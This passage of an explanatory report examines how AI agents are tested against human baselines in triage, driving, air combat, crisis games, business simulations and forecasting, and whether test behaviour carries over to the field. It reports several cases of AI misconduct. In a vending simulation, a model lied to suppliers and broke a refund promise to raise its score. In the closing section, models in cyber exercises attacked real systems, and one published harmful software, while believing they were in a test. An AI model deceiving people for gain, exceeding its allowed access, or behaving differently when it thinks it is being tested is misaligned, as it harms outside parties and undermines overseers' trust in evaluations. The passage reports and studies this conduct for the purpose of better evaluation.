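People also can't replay a seed as if it were new, because a medic who has watched the helicopter turn back will expect it next time. Several different medics should therefore play each seed once. The agent should play it several times, with its memory cleared before each run, because it may not choose the same way twice.

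Shared seeds don't stop the two histories from diverging. For that, the tester can save the situation partway through and have someone else take over. Suppose medics and agents each play the first 20 minutes, and then half of the runs change hands. With made-up numbers, the average number of survivors might be:

| | Medic finishes | Agent finishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Medic starts** | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| **Agent starts** | 1.7 | 1.9 |

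A plain comparison would show only that medics save 2.1 people on average and agents save 1.9. The swaps show that replacing a medic with the agent results in 0.4 fewer survivors when the agent plays the opening and 0.2 more when it plays the rest, regardless of who plays the other half. A commander could reasonably conclude that a medic should do the initial sorting and then hand over to the agent.

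The other remedy is to score at fixed decision points. The tester prepares three situations, say from minutes 5, 15 and 25 of earlier runs, and puts each to every medic and every agent. Because everyone faces the same situations, their choices can be compared directly. But nobody has to deal with the consequences of an earlier choice, and a frozen scene doesn't test whether an agent keeps up with events. Both kinds of test are therefore worth running, with the fixed points used to compare choices and the free runs to see whether the agent can carry them out in time.

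### Scoring without a right answer

Counting survivors is a good starting score for a free run. But using it alone favors one side of the dispute, since some medics would rather make sure of saving somebody than save the most people on average. A tester should report both the average number of survivors and the share of runs in which nobody survived, each calculated over many runs, and let the commander weigh them.

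A second option is to measure agreement with a human. In *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Kohane (2024) had three language models decide which patient in each of 200 pairs a clinic should see first, and compared their answers with his own. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.22 to 0.34 on pairs marked as easy and from 0.01 to 0.11 on hard pairs, which is little better than chance.

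The models are old, but the design problem still matters. Only one clinician set the standard, so we can't tell whether 0.01 is a bad result or about what a second clinician would have got. The choice of standard also affects which model looks best. In another part of the study, the models' rankings shifted considerably when Kohane changed his standard to put patients with eye pain first.

Expert ranking without labels is a third option. It works like DARPA's blind choice, except that experts rank every decision. Experts can often recognise a reasonable decision that they wouldn't have made themselves, which agreement scoring misses. They should see only what the decider knew at the time, because an expert who knows that the helicopter was late will think worse of anyone who relied on it. They should also be able to mark a decision as unacceptable, because a low rank can mean that the expert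 has different values, but a decision that nearly all experts reject is probably a mistake.

The last option is to see where the agent falls within the range of human results. The tester calculates the same statistic for the agent and each human, then checks whether the agent would stand out. This option is closest to the idea DARPA borrowed from medical imaging, and it guards against a problem with agreement scoring.

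### How an agent can look more human than any human

Suppose 20 experts decide who gets the two bags of blood, and they split 12 to 8. Of the 190 possible pairs of experts, 66 are within the group of 12 and 28 are within the group of 8, so 94 pairs, or 49.5 percent, agree.

An agent that always gives the majority's answer agrees with 12 of the 20 experts, or 60 percent. An expert in the majority agrees with only 11 of the other 19 (58 percent), and one in the minority agrees with 7 of them (37 percent). By this measure the agent is "more human" than every one of the experts, because its answers leave out their disagreement.

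An agent that reproduced the disagreement would do worse. If it chose the majority's answer 60 percent of the time and the minority's 40 percent, it would agree with a randomly chosen expert 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A developer who tunes an agent to raise its agreement score will therefore unintentionally push it towards the majority answer in every case.

With several cases, a tester can compare how often the agent and each expert side with the majority. Suppose 20 experts split 12–8 on each of ten cases, and each expert's answer on one case is independent of her answers on the others. The average expert sides with the majority six times, and the chance that a given expert does so all ten times is 0.6 percent, so an agent that does it every time is quite unlike the experts. But if the experts form two stable camps, the same 12 side with the majority every time, and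 the agent looks like any of them. The tester can tell these two situations apart only by keeping each expert's answers to all ten cases, and many studies publish only the totals.

As with the smaller reference pools, the view held by most of 20 randomly chosen experts may not be the majority view in the profession, where plausibly between 39 and 78 percent could hold it.

It is still acceptable to build an agent that follows the majority. A commander may want one because it is predictable and most of his medics would accept it. The developer should then describe the agent as following the majority of 20 named experts, not as deciding like a human.

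### What a published baseline should include

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for evaluations of AI models in chemistry and biology, but its items on human baselines would suit triage equally well. A report that follows it gives:

- the number of participants, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them
- the human results, with a reason if the summary figure differs from the one used for the model
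- any differences between the human test and the AI test
- the conditions of the human test, including the resources people could use
- if there was no human baseline, the reason, and what the testers used instead.

For a scenario that unfolds over time, testers should also report the time limits, the type of scenario, the seeds, the rule for excluding people, and every participant's decisions.

Few reports give enough detail about how their tests were run. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 tests of how well models understand images. Only 49 reported a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people who took the test. For the other 48, readers can't tell whether people had ten seconds per picture or ten minutes. Model developers' reports have similar gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports on leading models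 from spring 2025 against the STREAM standard. The developers gave many of the details inconsistently, and a few were missing from all three reports.

ARC-AGI-3 documents its human testing much better than most benchmarks. The ARC Prize Foundation has published details of recruitment, pay, time limits and exclusions, along with step-by-step replays of the public games. However, the paper lists 486 participants, while ARC Prize's later account of the human study lists 458.

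## Results against humans in driving, air combat, crisis games, business and forecasting

Driverless cars have a much longer working record than triage agents. Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company, Alphabet, compares its cars with human drivers in two ways. Before it lets new software drive unsupervised, it compares the software with a computer model of a sober driver who never looks away from the road. Afterwards, it compares the cars' crash records with those of everyone who drives in the same places. Neither comparison needs a panel of experts, because nobody disputes that a crash is a bad result.

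### The driver who never looks away

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo uses the model driver, called NIEON for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". In each test scenario, another road user does something surprising, such as jumping from the back of a double-parked truck, and the car has to brake or swerve.

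The model's response time depends on how quickly the surprise develops:

response time = *a* + *b* × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time runs from the first sign of the surprise to its completion. As Waymo (2022) explains, a driver reacts quickly when the car in front brakes hard and more slowly when a situation builds up gradually. With made-up values of 0.4 seconds for *a* and 0.5 for *b*, a driver takes 0.5 seconds to respond to a surprise that builds up over 0.2 seconds, and 1.4 seconds to respond to one that builds up over 2 seconds. At 30 miles an hour, the car travels another 12 metres in the extra 0.9 seconds.

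Waymo fitted the formula to real drivers who were watching the road. It can make the test stricter by lowering *a*, which is roughly like choosing a driver who reacts faster. Waymo uses a lower *a* for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles.

The model then simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts only the best outcome. A real driver has to pick one without knowing how the others would turn out. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) calls the model pioneering because it covers steering as well as braking. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no real driver matches the model, since everybody looks away sometimes.

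Waymo simulated more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix and sorted them into 35 groups by type of conflict. The car had to do at least as well as the model in every group, on both collisions and likely serious injuries, so that good results at junctions couldn't hide bad ones with pedestrians. Kusano and colleagues report that the car passed, but they give no collision counts for either side, so readers can't tell by how much.

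Even a collision count can need interpretation. A new version of Waymo's software braked early and hard for pedestrians whom the previous version had passed closely, and it hit more of them in simulation. Waymo's team considered the new behaviour more cautious, and they left the software as it was because it still met the standard.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, reconstructed fatal crashes from ten years of records in Chandler, Arizona, and put Waymo's software in the place of the driver who had to respond. In 16 conflicts, the software prevented 12 collisions, while a model driver prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 percent, and the model driver reduced it by 84 percent.

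A difference of two collisions could easily be chance. The injury result is more convincing, because Waymo's software had the lower risk in all 16 cases. But the model driver starts each conflict from wherever Waymo's software had put the car. The test therefore compares only reactions, and can't show whether a careful person would have slowed down earlier and avoided the conflict.

### 271 million miles on city streets

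Waymo's safety page covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver, up to June 2026. The cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Over the same distance, human drivers would have been in about 1,023 injury crashes, compared with about 182 for Waymo. The cars were also in 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, roughly 3 compared with an expected 58 for human drivers.

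The human drivers in this comparison are everyone who drives an ordinary passenger vehicle on the same kinds of street, including people who are drunk, tired or texting. The comparison can help show what happens to a city when Waymo's cars replace average driving, but not how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo would like to know that too, but nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

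Waymo adjusts the human figure in two ways. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without the second adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74 percent. Waymo didn't correct for unreported crashes in which an airbag went off, because nobody has estimated how many there are. The reduction in airbag crashes was also 82 percent, so the adjustment doesn't explain the result.

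The advantage varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. *Rise of the machines*, an independent study, found that Waymo's cars were seldom the striking vehicle, so the Waymo was probably the car in front in many of the rear-end crashes.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, carried out that study. Its researchers read Waymo's crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that, over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes.

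The agreement on injuries is reassuring because IIHS does not sell cars. The results for individual cities are less consistent. IIHS found 76 percent fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies counted different crashes over different periods, and only Waymo's adjusts for where in the city its cars drive. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), IIHS also argues that America's patchwork of safety data makes accurate comparison difficult.

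Waymo's cars can also request information from a remote worker in confusing situations, so the record measures the cars and their support staff together. Waymo doesn't yet publish a comparison with human drivers for deaths, because its cars haven't driven enough miles for a difference to be detectable.

### A closed freeway

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to overtake highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from running driverless cars on freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped all freeway rides, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas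 (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Waymo already knew that its cars could drive into highway work zones. It had paused freeway rides in May, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars after at least 13 had done so, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). After it resumed freeway service later in the year, its cars drove into work zones again. In November it issued two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its cars, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

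One recall concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo announced it while still working on the remedy. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car followed the directions of an officer who then briefly disappeared from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Federal investigators are also asking why the cars kept passing stopped school buses after a software update that should have prevented it.

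These failures are compatible with the 82 percent figure because Waymo's comparison excludes freeways and counts crashes, and the company reports no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes. The test against the model driver would also have missed the problem, since it covers sudden moves by other road users, not stationary objects such as cones.

A rare danger may barely change a car's average crash rate, even when that average covers every mile. Suppose one mile in 10,000 involves a closed lane or an officer directing traffic, and a car is 100 times as likely to crash there as elsewhere. Those miles would raise its overall crash rate by only about 1 percent. A city deciding whether to allow driverless cars should care mostly about the average, but road workers have good reason to ask for a separate crash rate for closed lanes.

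Shared software makes this more urgent because cars that run it can repeat each other's mistakes. If one human driver misreads a closure, the next may well read it correctly, but three Waymo cars entered the same closure.

Testers can look for such gaps before release, though they will not find them all. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver had taken over from the car. About a quarter involved situations missing from their scenario library, often vehicles leaving driveways or parking spaces in unexpected ways. They added these situations to the library.

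### Dogfights in a simulator and in the air

In August 2020, DARPA held a contest between eight teams' air combat agents and matched the winner against an experienced F-16 pilot. The agent, built by Heron Systems, a small company, won all five simulated dogfights. If the two had been equally good, the agent would have had about a 3 percent chance of winning all five.

The conditions favoured the agent. It always received its opponent's exact position, while the pilot had to search for the agent through a virtual-reality headset. It also made head-on gun attacks, which the Air Force forbids in training because they risk a collision, so the pilot had spent years learning to avoid them. Both sides had only guns. The agent was clearly better in this simulation, but a real fighter pilot also has to find the enemy and decide whether to fight at all.

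The contest was part of Air Combat Evolution, a DARPA program that used dogfighting to study whether pilots would trust an agent. In *Collaborative Air Combat Autonomy Program Makes Strides* (2021), DARPA describes how it measured this trust. A pilot in the rear seat of a small jet worked on a separate battle-management task while an agent appeared to fly, though a safety pilot in the front seat was moving the controls as the agent directed. Sensors recorded the rear pilot's physical responses, and researchers compared the time the pilot spent on the task with the time spent looking out of the window to check on the agent.

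This is a clever design, because checking takes time away from other work. But it measures trust in the agent's flying, and a pilot who is happy with the flying might still not want the agent to choose a target.

Agents flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. In the final month, an agent fought practice dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Safety pilots were on board but didn't need to take over during the dogfights. The Air Force did not announce who won, so the flights show that the agent could manoeuvre safely near another aircraft but not whether it fought better than a person.

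After riding in the X-62A in May 2024, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said he would trust the agent to decide whether to launch weapons (Copp, 2024, *An AI-powered fighter jet took the Air Force's leader for a historic ride*). His statement about delegation is unusually direct, but it came from one supporter of the program after one flight.

In 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab let an agent from Helsing fly a Gripen E fighter in exercises at longer range, including one against a real aircraft. The agent manoeuvred by itself and told the pilot when to fire, so in the levels of authority described earlier, it could execute the flying but only suggest the shot. Saab presented this as a demonstration, not as a contest with human pilots. The 2020 simulation is therefore still better evidence of whether an agent can beat a human pilot, although it was less realistic.

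### Crisis games

Unlike a dogfight, an international crisis often has no winner, and experienced officials disagree about what to do in one. Crisis games therefore resemble the two medics' disagreement more closely than air combat does.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, grouped into teams, play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China. They then had OpenAI language models play whole teams in the same scenario. Because the scenario had no correct move, they compared how often people and models chose each action.

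The humans and the models agreed in broad terms but differed significantly on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. A model also behaved differently when it decided directly for a team than when it first wrote out a discussion between the players. In those discussions the imaginary players agreed far too readily, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony".

The models also failed to reproduce differences between people. Describing all the players as pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to what the simulated teams did. This matters more than the average level of aggression for anyone who wants an agent to stand in for a particular commander. Developers of triage agents have steered language models more successfully, but they described how to make one specific trade-off, whereas a label such as "pacifist" does not specify what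 to do about a naval blockade.

These models are now old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three later ones, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, as rival leaders in a nuclear crisis. The models reasoned about what their opponents believed and sometimes signalled intentions they did not mean to carry out. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the 21 games. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence.

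The agents in Payne's games may be far more warlike than people, but the games had no human players to compare them with. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that record isn't a fair comparison, because real leaders face real consequences and people who play war games know that nobody will die. A fair comparison would use experts playing the same game under the same rules. The experts in Lamparth and colleagues' study played a different crisis, so their choices can't provide that comparison.

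Twenty-one games between three models are also a small sample. If every match rewards the player who holds more territory at the end, the high rate of nuclear use could be due as much to the rules as to the models. A tester could check this by changing the rules and seeing whether the rate falls. Payne did find that GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

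A test of variety should compare whole sets of choices, because an average can hide differences, as it did in SoarTech's early tests. Suppose that four expert teams negotiate, four send ships and two strike. A model that always sends ships might have the same average level of escalation, but it would never choose the most peaceful response or the most violent one.

### Running a company

Business simulations are easier to judge because they produce a score in money. Mudassir, Munir and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs*, had 344 students and senior bank executives run a car company in a simulation of the American market, and had GPT-4o play the same game. The goal was to raise the company's value without losing the confidence of a virtual board, which could dismiss the player.

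GPT-4o beat the best of 344 human players on most measures, including profitability. This was a demanding comparison because the top scorers were probably lucky as well as good. But the board dismissed GPT-4o sooner than it dismissed the best students. The model had optimised for steady conditions and coped badly when a shock modelled on the COVID-19 pandemic cut demand. The best executives made a similar mistake.

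*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine to stock and run over many months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the human baseline, but its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. Some runs failed after a small misunderstanding. In one, the model treated its business as closed and, when the daily fee was still charged, tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime.

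The human baseline was one person who played once, for five hours. A single run can't show whether people also have occasional disasters, so the test supports little more than the claim that the model earned more on average than this person did.

A successor, Vending-Bench 2, has no human player. Instead, its makers, Andon Labs, estimate that a good strategy would earn about $63,000 in a simulated year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 set a record with $8,017, about 13 percent of that. Such an estimate does not allow for the mistakes a person would make, and no person has shown that it is achievable under the same conditions. A model could therefore earn far less than the estimate and still earn more than any human would.

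Andon Labs' *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also reports that the model earned some of its money by promising a customer a refund and then deciding not to pay it, and by lying to suppliers to get better prices. The score measured only the bank balance, so both counted in the model's favor. Many human managers would have accepted a lower score rather than do the same, which is a reason to record how people play as well as what they earn.

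### Forecasting

Forecasting mostly avoids the problem of having no clearly right answer, because the outcome eventually becomes known. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests in which people and bots give probabilities for future events.

Bots took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, the first time any bot had won it (Agence France-Presse, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). A separate comparison used a harder human standard, a team of ten professional forecasters. They beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August, a statistical tie (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). The gap had been similarly small in the spring, but was 20 points a year before that.

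Metaculus scores forecasts on a logarithmic scale. For a yes-or-no question, the gap between two forecasters is:

gap = 100 × ln(*p*₁/*p*₂)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that each gave to what happened. If professionals gave 80 percent to an event that occurred and bots gave it 65.5 percent, the gap would be 20 points. If the gap were 0.26 points, the bots would have given it 79.8 percent.

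Two teams can tie even when one is better. Suppose the true chance of each event is 70 percent, and one team always gives 70 percent while the other gives 60. The better team leads by only about 2.2 points per question on average, scoring 15 points more than the other when the event happens and 29 fewer when it doesn't. Around 340 independent questions would be needed to distinguish a lead of that size clearly from chance. Such a small difference can still matter to someone who makes many decisions, but it wouldn't change the decision of the medic with two bags of blood, since 60 and 70 percent are both above her threshold of 50.

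Forecasting contests usually allow time for research, and their organisers write questions that will have clear answers. The medic has only minutes, and her question about the helicopter may depend on a radio message that no bot has seen. A good forecast would still help her estimate the odds, but it would not resolve the conflict of values.

### What "human" meant in each case

| Test | Human standard | Score | Result |
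|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | A modelled driver who is always attentive | Simulated collisions and injury risk | Waymo's software did better in 16 reconstructed conflicts |
| City driving | All drivers in the same areas | Injury crashes per mile | Waymo had 82 percent fewer |
| Simulated dogfights | One experienced pilot | Fights won | The agent won 5–0 |
| US–China crisis game | Teams drawn from 214 experts | How often each action was chosen | Broad agreement, with different particular choices |
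| Car company | The best of 344 students and executives | Company performance and time in the job | GPT-4o led on most measures but lost its job sooner |
| Vending machine | One person, one run | Money at the end | Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more on average, with some collapses |
| Forecasting | Ten professionals as a team | Accuracy once the answer is known | A statistical tie |

The forecasting team is probably the hardest human benchmark to beat, because combining ten forecasts cancels many individual errors. The vending machine benchmark is the least informative, because it comes from a single player. "Better than humans" would therefore be a much stronger claim in forecasting than in running a vending machine, even if both agents won by the same margin.

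The agents' clearest victories also came where people agree on what counts as success. Drivers want to avoid crashes, and both sides in a dogfight want to win. In the crisis game, experts disagreed about what to do, and the researchers could describe how the models differed from people but not say which had decided better. Triage involves both kinds of problem, since medics agree about what to do with a slipped tourniquet but not about who should get scarce blood.

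## Whether behaviour in the test predicts behaviour in the field

Everything researchers know about aligned triage agents comes from tests in which nobody could die, whereas Waymo's crash figures come from real streets. A commander who relies on those tests assumes that medics and agents will decide in the field roughly as they did in the tests. Researchers have begun to check this assumption for medics. The most detailed evidence on agents comes from cybersecurity and is not reassuring.

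### What makes a test realistic

DARPA requires a test to have psychological fidelity, meaning that it evokes the thinking and stress of the real decision. This does not depend on realistic graphics, and DARPA's examples of ways to present a scenario include text, audio-visual material and games. A page of text that gives a medic thirty seconds to choose between two men can have much more psychological fidelity than a detailed virtual battlefield with no time limit.

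The unfamiliar controls that put medics at a disadvantage against agents can also distort the medics' profiles. *Virtual Reality Simulation for Assessment of Hemorrhage Control and SALT Triage Performance* warns that emergency responders may have been slower because they were still learning the controllers. The simulator also occasionally failed to register a treatment because the responder had placed the tool slightly out of position. In a test of search or stay, a medic who spends an extra minute struggling with a virtual tourniquet would seem to prefer staying with her patient. In *Mass Casualty Incident Training in Immersive Virtual Reality*, participants first practised in a quiet street with six healthy residents and no accident. They spent almost six minutes there on average, longer than in any of the three easiest accident scenes.

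Once people know the controls, wearing a headset may make little difference to their scores. In *Immersive Virtual Reality Assessments of Working Memory and Psychomotor Skills* (2025), scores in virtual reality correlated moderately to strongly with scores on desktop versions of the same tests. But both versions could still be poor predictors of what people do at work.

SoarTech's probes also leave out much of the medic's job. Cohn and colleagues divide a decision into understanding the situation, forming a plan and carrying it out, and designed their probes for the planning phase. In the field, a medic has to notice that a tourniquet has slipped before she can weigh one patient against another.

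### Emergency doctors in a simulator and at work

Ordinary emergency medicine offers a more direct check. In *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making*, Mohan, Switzer and colleagues (2026) had 45 physicians play a 45-minute simulated shift at a hospital without a trauma centre. They decided whether to transfer each injured patient to a better-equipped hospital. Vital signs changed every ten seconds, patients without injuries took up time, and badly hurt patients died if nobody treated them. Almost all the physicians interviewed found the simulation realistic. The researchers could also see what 38 of the physicians had done with real patients over about three years.

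Mohan and colleagues separated two parts of each physician's behaviour. Sensitivity is how well a physician tells severe injuries from minor ones. The threshold is how reluctant the physician is to transfer someone. If *H* is the share of severely injured patients a physician transfers and *F* is the share of slightly injured ones:

- sensitivity = ln(*H*/(1 − *H*)) − ln(*F*/(1 − *F*))
- threshold = −ln(*F*/(1 − *F*))

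In the simulator, the physicians transferred 84 percent of severely injured patients and 37 percent of slightly injured ones, which gives a sensitivity of 2.2 and a threshold of 0.5. At work, the median physician transferred 2 severely injured patients a year, out of a median of 9, and 15 slightly injured ones out of 579. Those figures give a sensitivity of 2.4 and a threshold of 3.6. The physicians recognised severe injuries about equally well in both settings, but were far more reluctant to transfer patients at work.

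Part of this change is reasonable. Half of the simulated trauma patients had severe injuries, compared with fewer than 2 percent of real ones, so a physician who is unsure about a real patient has more reason to assume the injury is minor. The simulator also made decisions easier by offering 25 tests and treatments instead of the 250 in an earlier version, and Mohan and colleagues suspect that this simplification distorted their measurements.

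The study found no clear sign that the physicians who were most reluctant in the simulator were also the most reluctant at work. The correlation between their thresholds in the two settings was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.51. A shift in everyone's threshold would have done little harm if the order had held. Sensitivity in the simulator predicted sensitivity at work only among physicians who saw at least ten severely injured patients a year, where the correlation was 0.46.

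This matters for aligned agents because the threshold for transferring a patient resembles an attribute. It partly reflects how a physician weighs an unnecessary transfer against a missed injury, whereas sensitivity is closer to skill. The physicians also responded consistently to similar cases in the simulator, so consistency across probes doesn't show that a tendency will carry over to real patients. However, 38 physicians are too few to settle the question, because a study of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.4 about 30 percent of the time.

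### Triage profiles in open scenes

McVay and colleagues ran a similar check for DARPA's program, but compared the probes with virtual reality rather than real casualties. In the freer virtual scenes, people's attribute profiles predicted the order in which they treated casualties, whom they evacuated and how they tagged casualties by priority. The researchers also list effects on "proximity", which probably means how people positioned themselves around casualties, and on responses to a threat introduced during the scene.

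These are sensible behaviours to predict, but McVay and colleagues give no effect sizes and do not say which attribute predicted which behaviour. If the exercise involved the same 64 people as their main analysis, a correlation could be statistically significant but too weak to help a commander much in judging any one medic. If the team tested all 20 possible pairings of the four attributes and five behaviours, about one would also be significant by chance.

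A trial by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory could supply some of the missing numbers. In October 2025, the laboratory measured participants' attributes in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality, at barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. Participants also reviewed decisions by an agent that was aligned or misaligned with them, and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (2026) describes the trial but gives no results.

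McVay and colleagues did their validation with people, and they report no matching exercise in which aligned agents had to find and treat casualties in an open scene. An agent could match a medic closely on written probes and still act differently from her when it has to work out for itself who is bleeding.

### Spoiling the scenario on purpose

Testers can look for this kind of failure by running a scenario once as written and once with a single change.

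| Change | Example in triage | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Remove information | The report no longer gives the odds of survival | The agent invents odds or is as confident as before |
| Alter information | Two monitors show different pulses for one soldier | It uses the latest reading without checking |
| Delay information | A helicopter report arrives ten minutes late | It treats the report as current |
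| Degrade perception | Dust covers the camera | Its confidence does not fall |
| Add a shock | Shooting starts during a transfusion | It carries on with the old plan |

A tester can score the agent without a right answer by comparing how far its choices shift when conditions change with how far trusted medics' choices shift. Suppose 60 percent of medics give the blood to the soldier with the abdominal wound in clear weather, but only 30 percent do in fog. An agent that goes from 50 to 20 percent has responded to the fog as they did, despite starting from a different point. An agent that stays at 60 percent matched the medics in clear weather but ignored the fog. Testers should also include some changes that ought to make no difference, such as listing the two soldiers in reverse order.

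Imperfect perception is worth testing separately because an agent with the right values can still abandon a living patient. Suppose one casualty in ten is dead, and a drone's camera reports "not breathing" for 95 percent of the dead and 2 percent of the living. A casualty reported as not breathing is then 84 percent likely to be dead. If dust raises the share of living casualties reported as not breathing to 30 percent, that likelihood falls to 26 percent. An agent that still assumes 84 percent will pass by many people it could have saved.

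Changing one thing at a time is best. *Mass Casualty Incident Training in Immersive Virtual Reality* made its accident scenes harder with a combination of more patients, crowds of bystanders and fading light. That suits training, but if performance drops in the hardest scene, nobody can tell which change caused the drop.

### From triage to cyber defence

A new domain is a harder test because almost everything changes at once. In cyber defence, which DARPA's program added in its second phase, Kitware's agents have to balance confidentiality (keeping data private), integrity (keeping it correct) and availability (keeping systems running). If an intruder gets into a hospital's records server, disconnecting it protects patients' privacy but leaves surgeons without the records for an hour. Two experienced defenders could disagree about whether to disconnect it, just as the two medics disagreed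 about the blood.

The method should carry over to cybersecurity more easily than the attributes. "Search or stay" has a natural counterpart, since a defender can clean one infected computer or look for others, but it is hard to see what merit would mean for a server. A team would need new attributes, probes and a reference pool, and the probes would have to be stressful enough. *Measuring Decision-Making Competence in Immersive Cybersecurity Training* notes that much of the training for people who run industrial systems still consists of slides, briefings and walk-throughs, without anything like the pressure of a real incident.

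So far, the published evidence covers only triage. Kitware is testing cyber defence agents in simulated networks, some based on language models and others on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), but it reports no alignment scores or delegation rates for them. McVay and colleagues' 2026 presentation still lists cyber defence as a possible future direction. The 85 percent preference for aligned agents therefore doesn't yet show whether a network defender would delegate to one.

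A simulated network can look almost exactly like a real one to a software agent, which is an advantage over a simulated battlefield. The drawback is that the agent may be unable to tell whether it is in the simulation or the real network.

### When an agent takes the real world for a test

Testers often worry that an agent will recognise a test and behave better than usual, but an agent can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' task was to find information hidden on a practice network. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner, they did have access.

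Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, and thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, after a longer investigation, it added a fourth incident and revised that view. It said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and now attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning about the evidence and recklessness in pursuing the task.

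In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself, the copies classified 79 percent of the pieces as likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's output had clearly identified only about 1 percent of them that way.

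Anthropic then replayed parts of the record with altered evidence. At one decisive point, stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that it might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which the model acted against outside systems stayed at about 45 percent. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet reliably stopped the model from publishing the software by the original route.

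Reminders also lost their effect quickly. When Anthropic inserted a message limiting the task to named systems, the model stopped in 90 percent of replays if the message came right before its next step, but in only 40 percent if three more steps had passed. A triage agent that obeys a rule in a short test could stop following it during a long night. Testers should therefore vary how long ago the agent received the rule.

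The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because its name was similar to the fictional company's. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped when it realised the mistake, but in most replays from that point it continued. A misconfigured network can't explain every such case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

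The models in these exercises were instructed to attack something, which no triage scenario involves, but the same measurement problem applies to triage. Suppose a triage agent makes the cautious choice 90 percent of the time when it treats the casualties as real and 50 percent when it treats them as simulated. If it takes 80 percent of test scenarios for simulations, it will choose cautiously 58 percent of the time in the test. If it takes only 10 percent of real cases for simulations, it will choose cautiously 86 percent of the time in the field. A medic whose profile matched the agent's in the test would then have delegated to an agent much more cautious than she is.

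Asking the agent whether it believes a situation is real is unreliable. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real harm in 13 percent of its answers to follow-up questions, and in 27 percent when Anthropic described the answer as a private note. A better check is to change only the details that make the test seem real and see whether the agent's choices change. A tester can also let the agent follow real cases and record its decisions without carrying them out.

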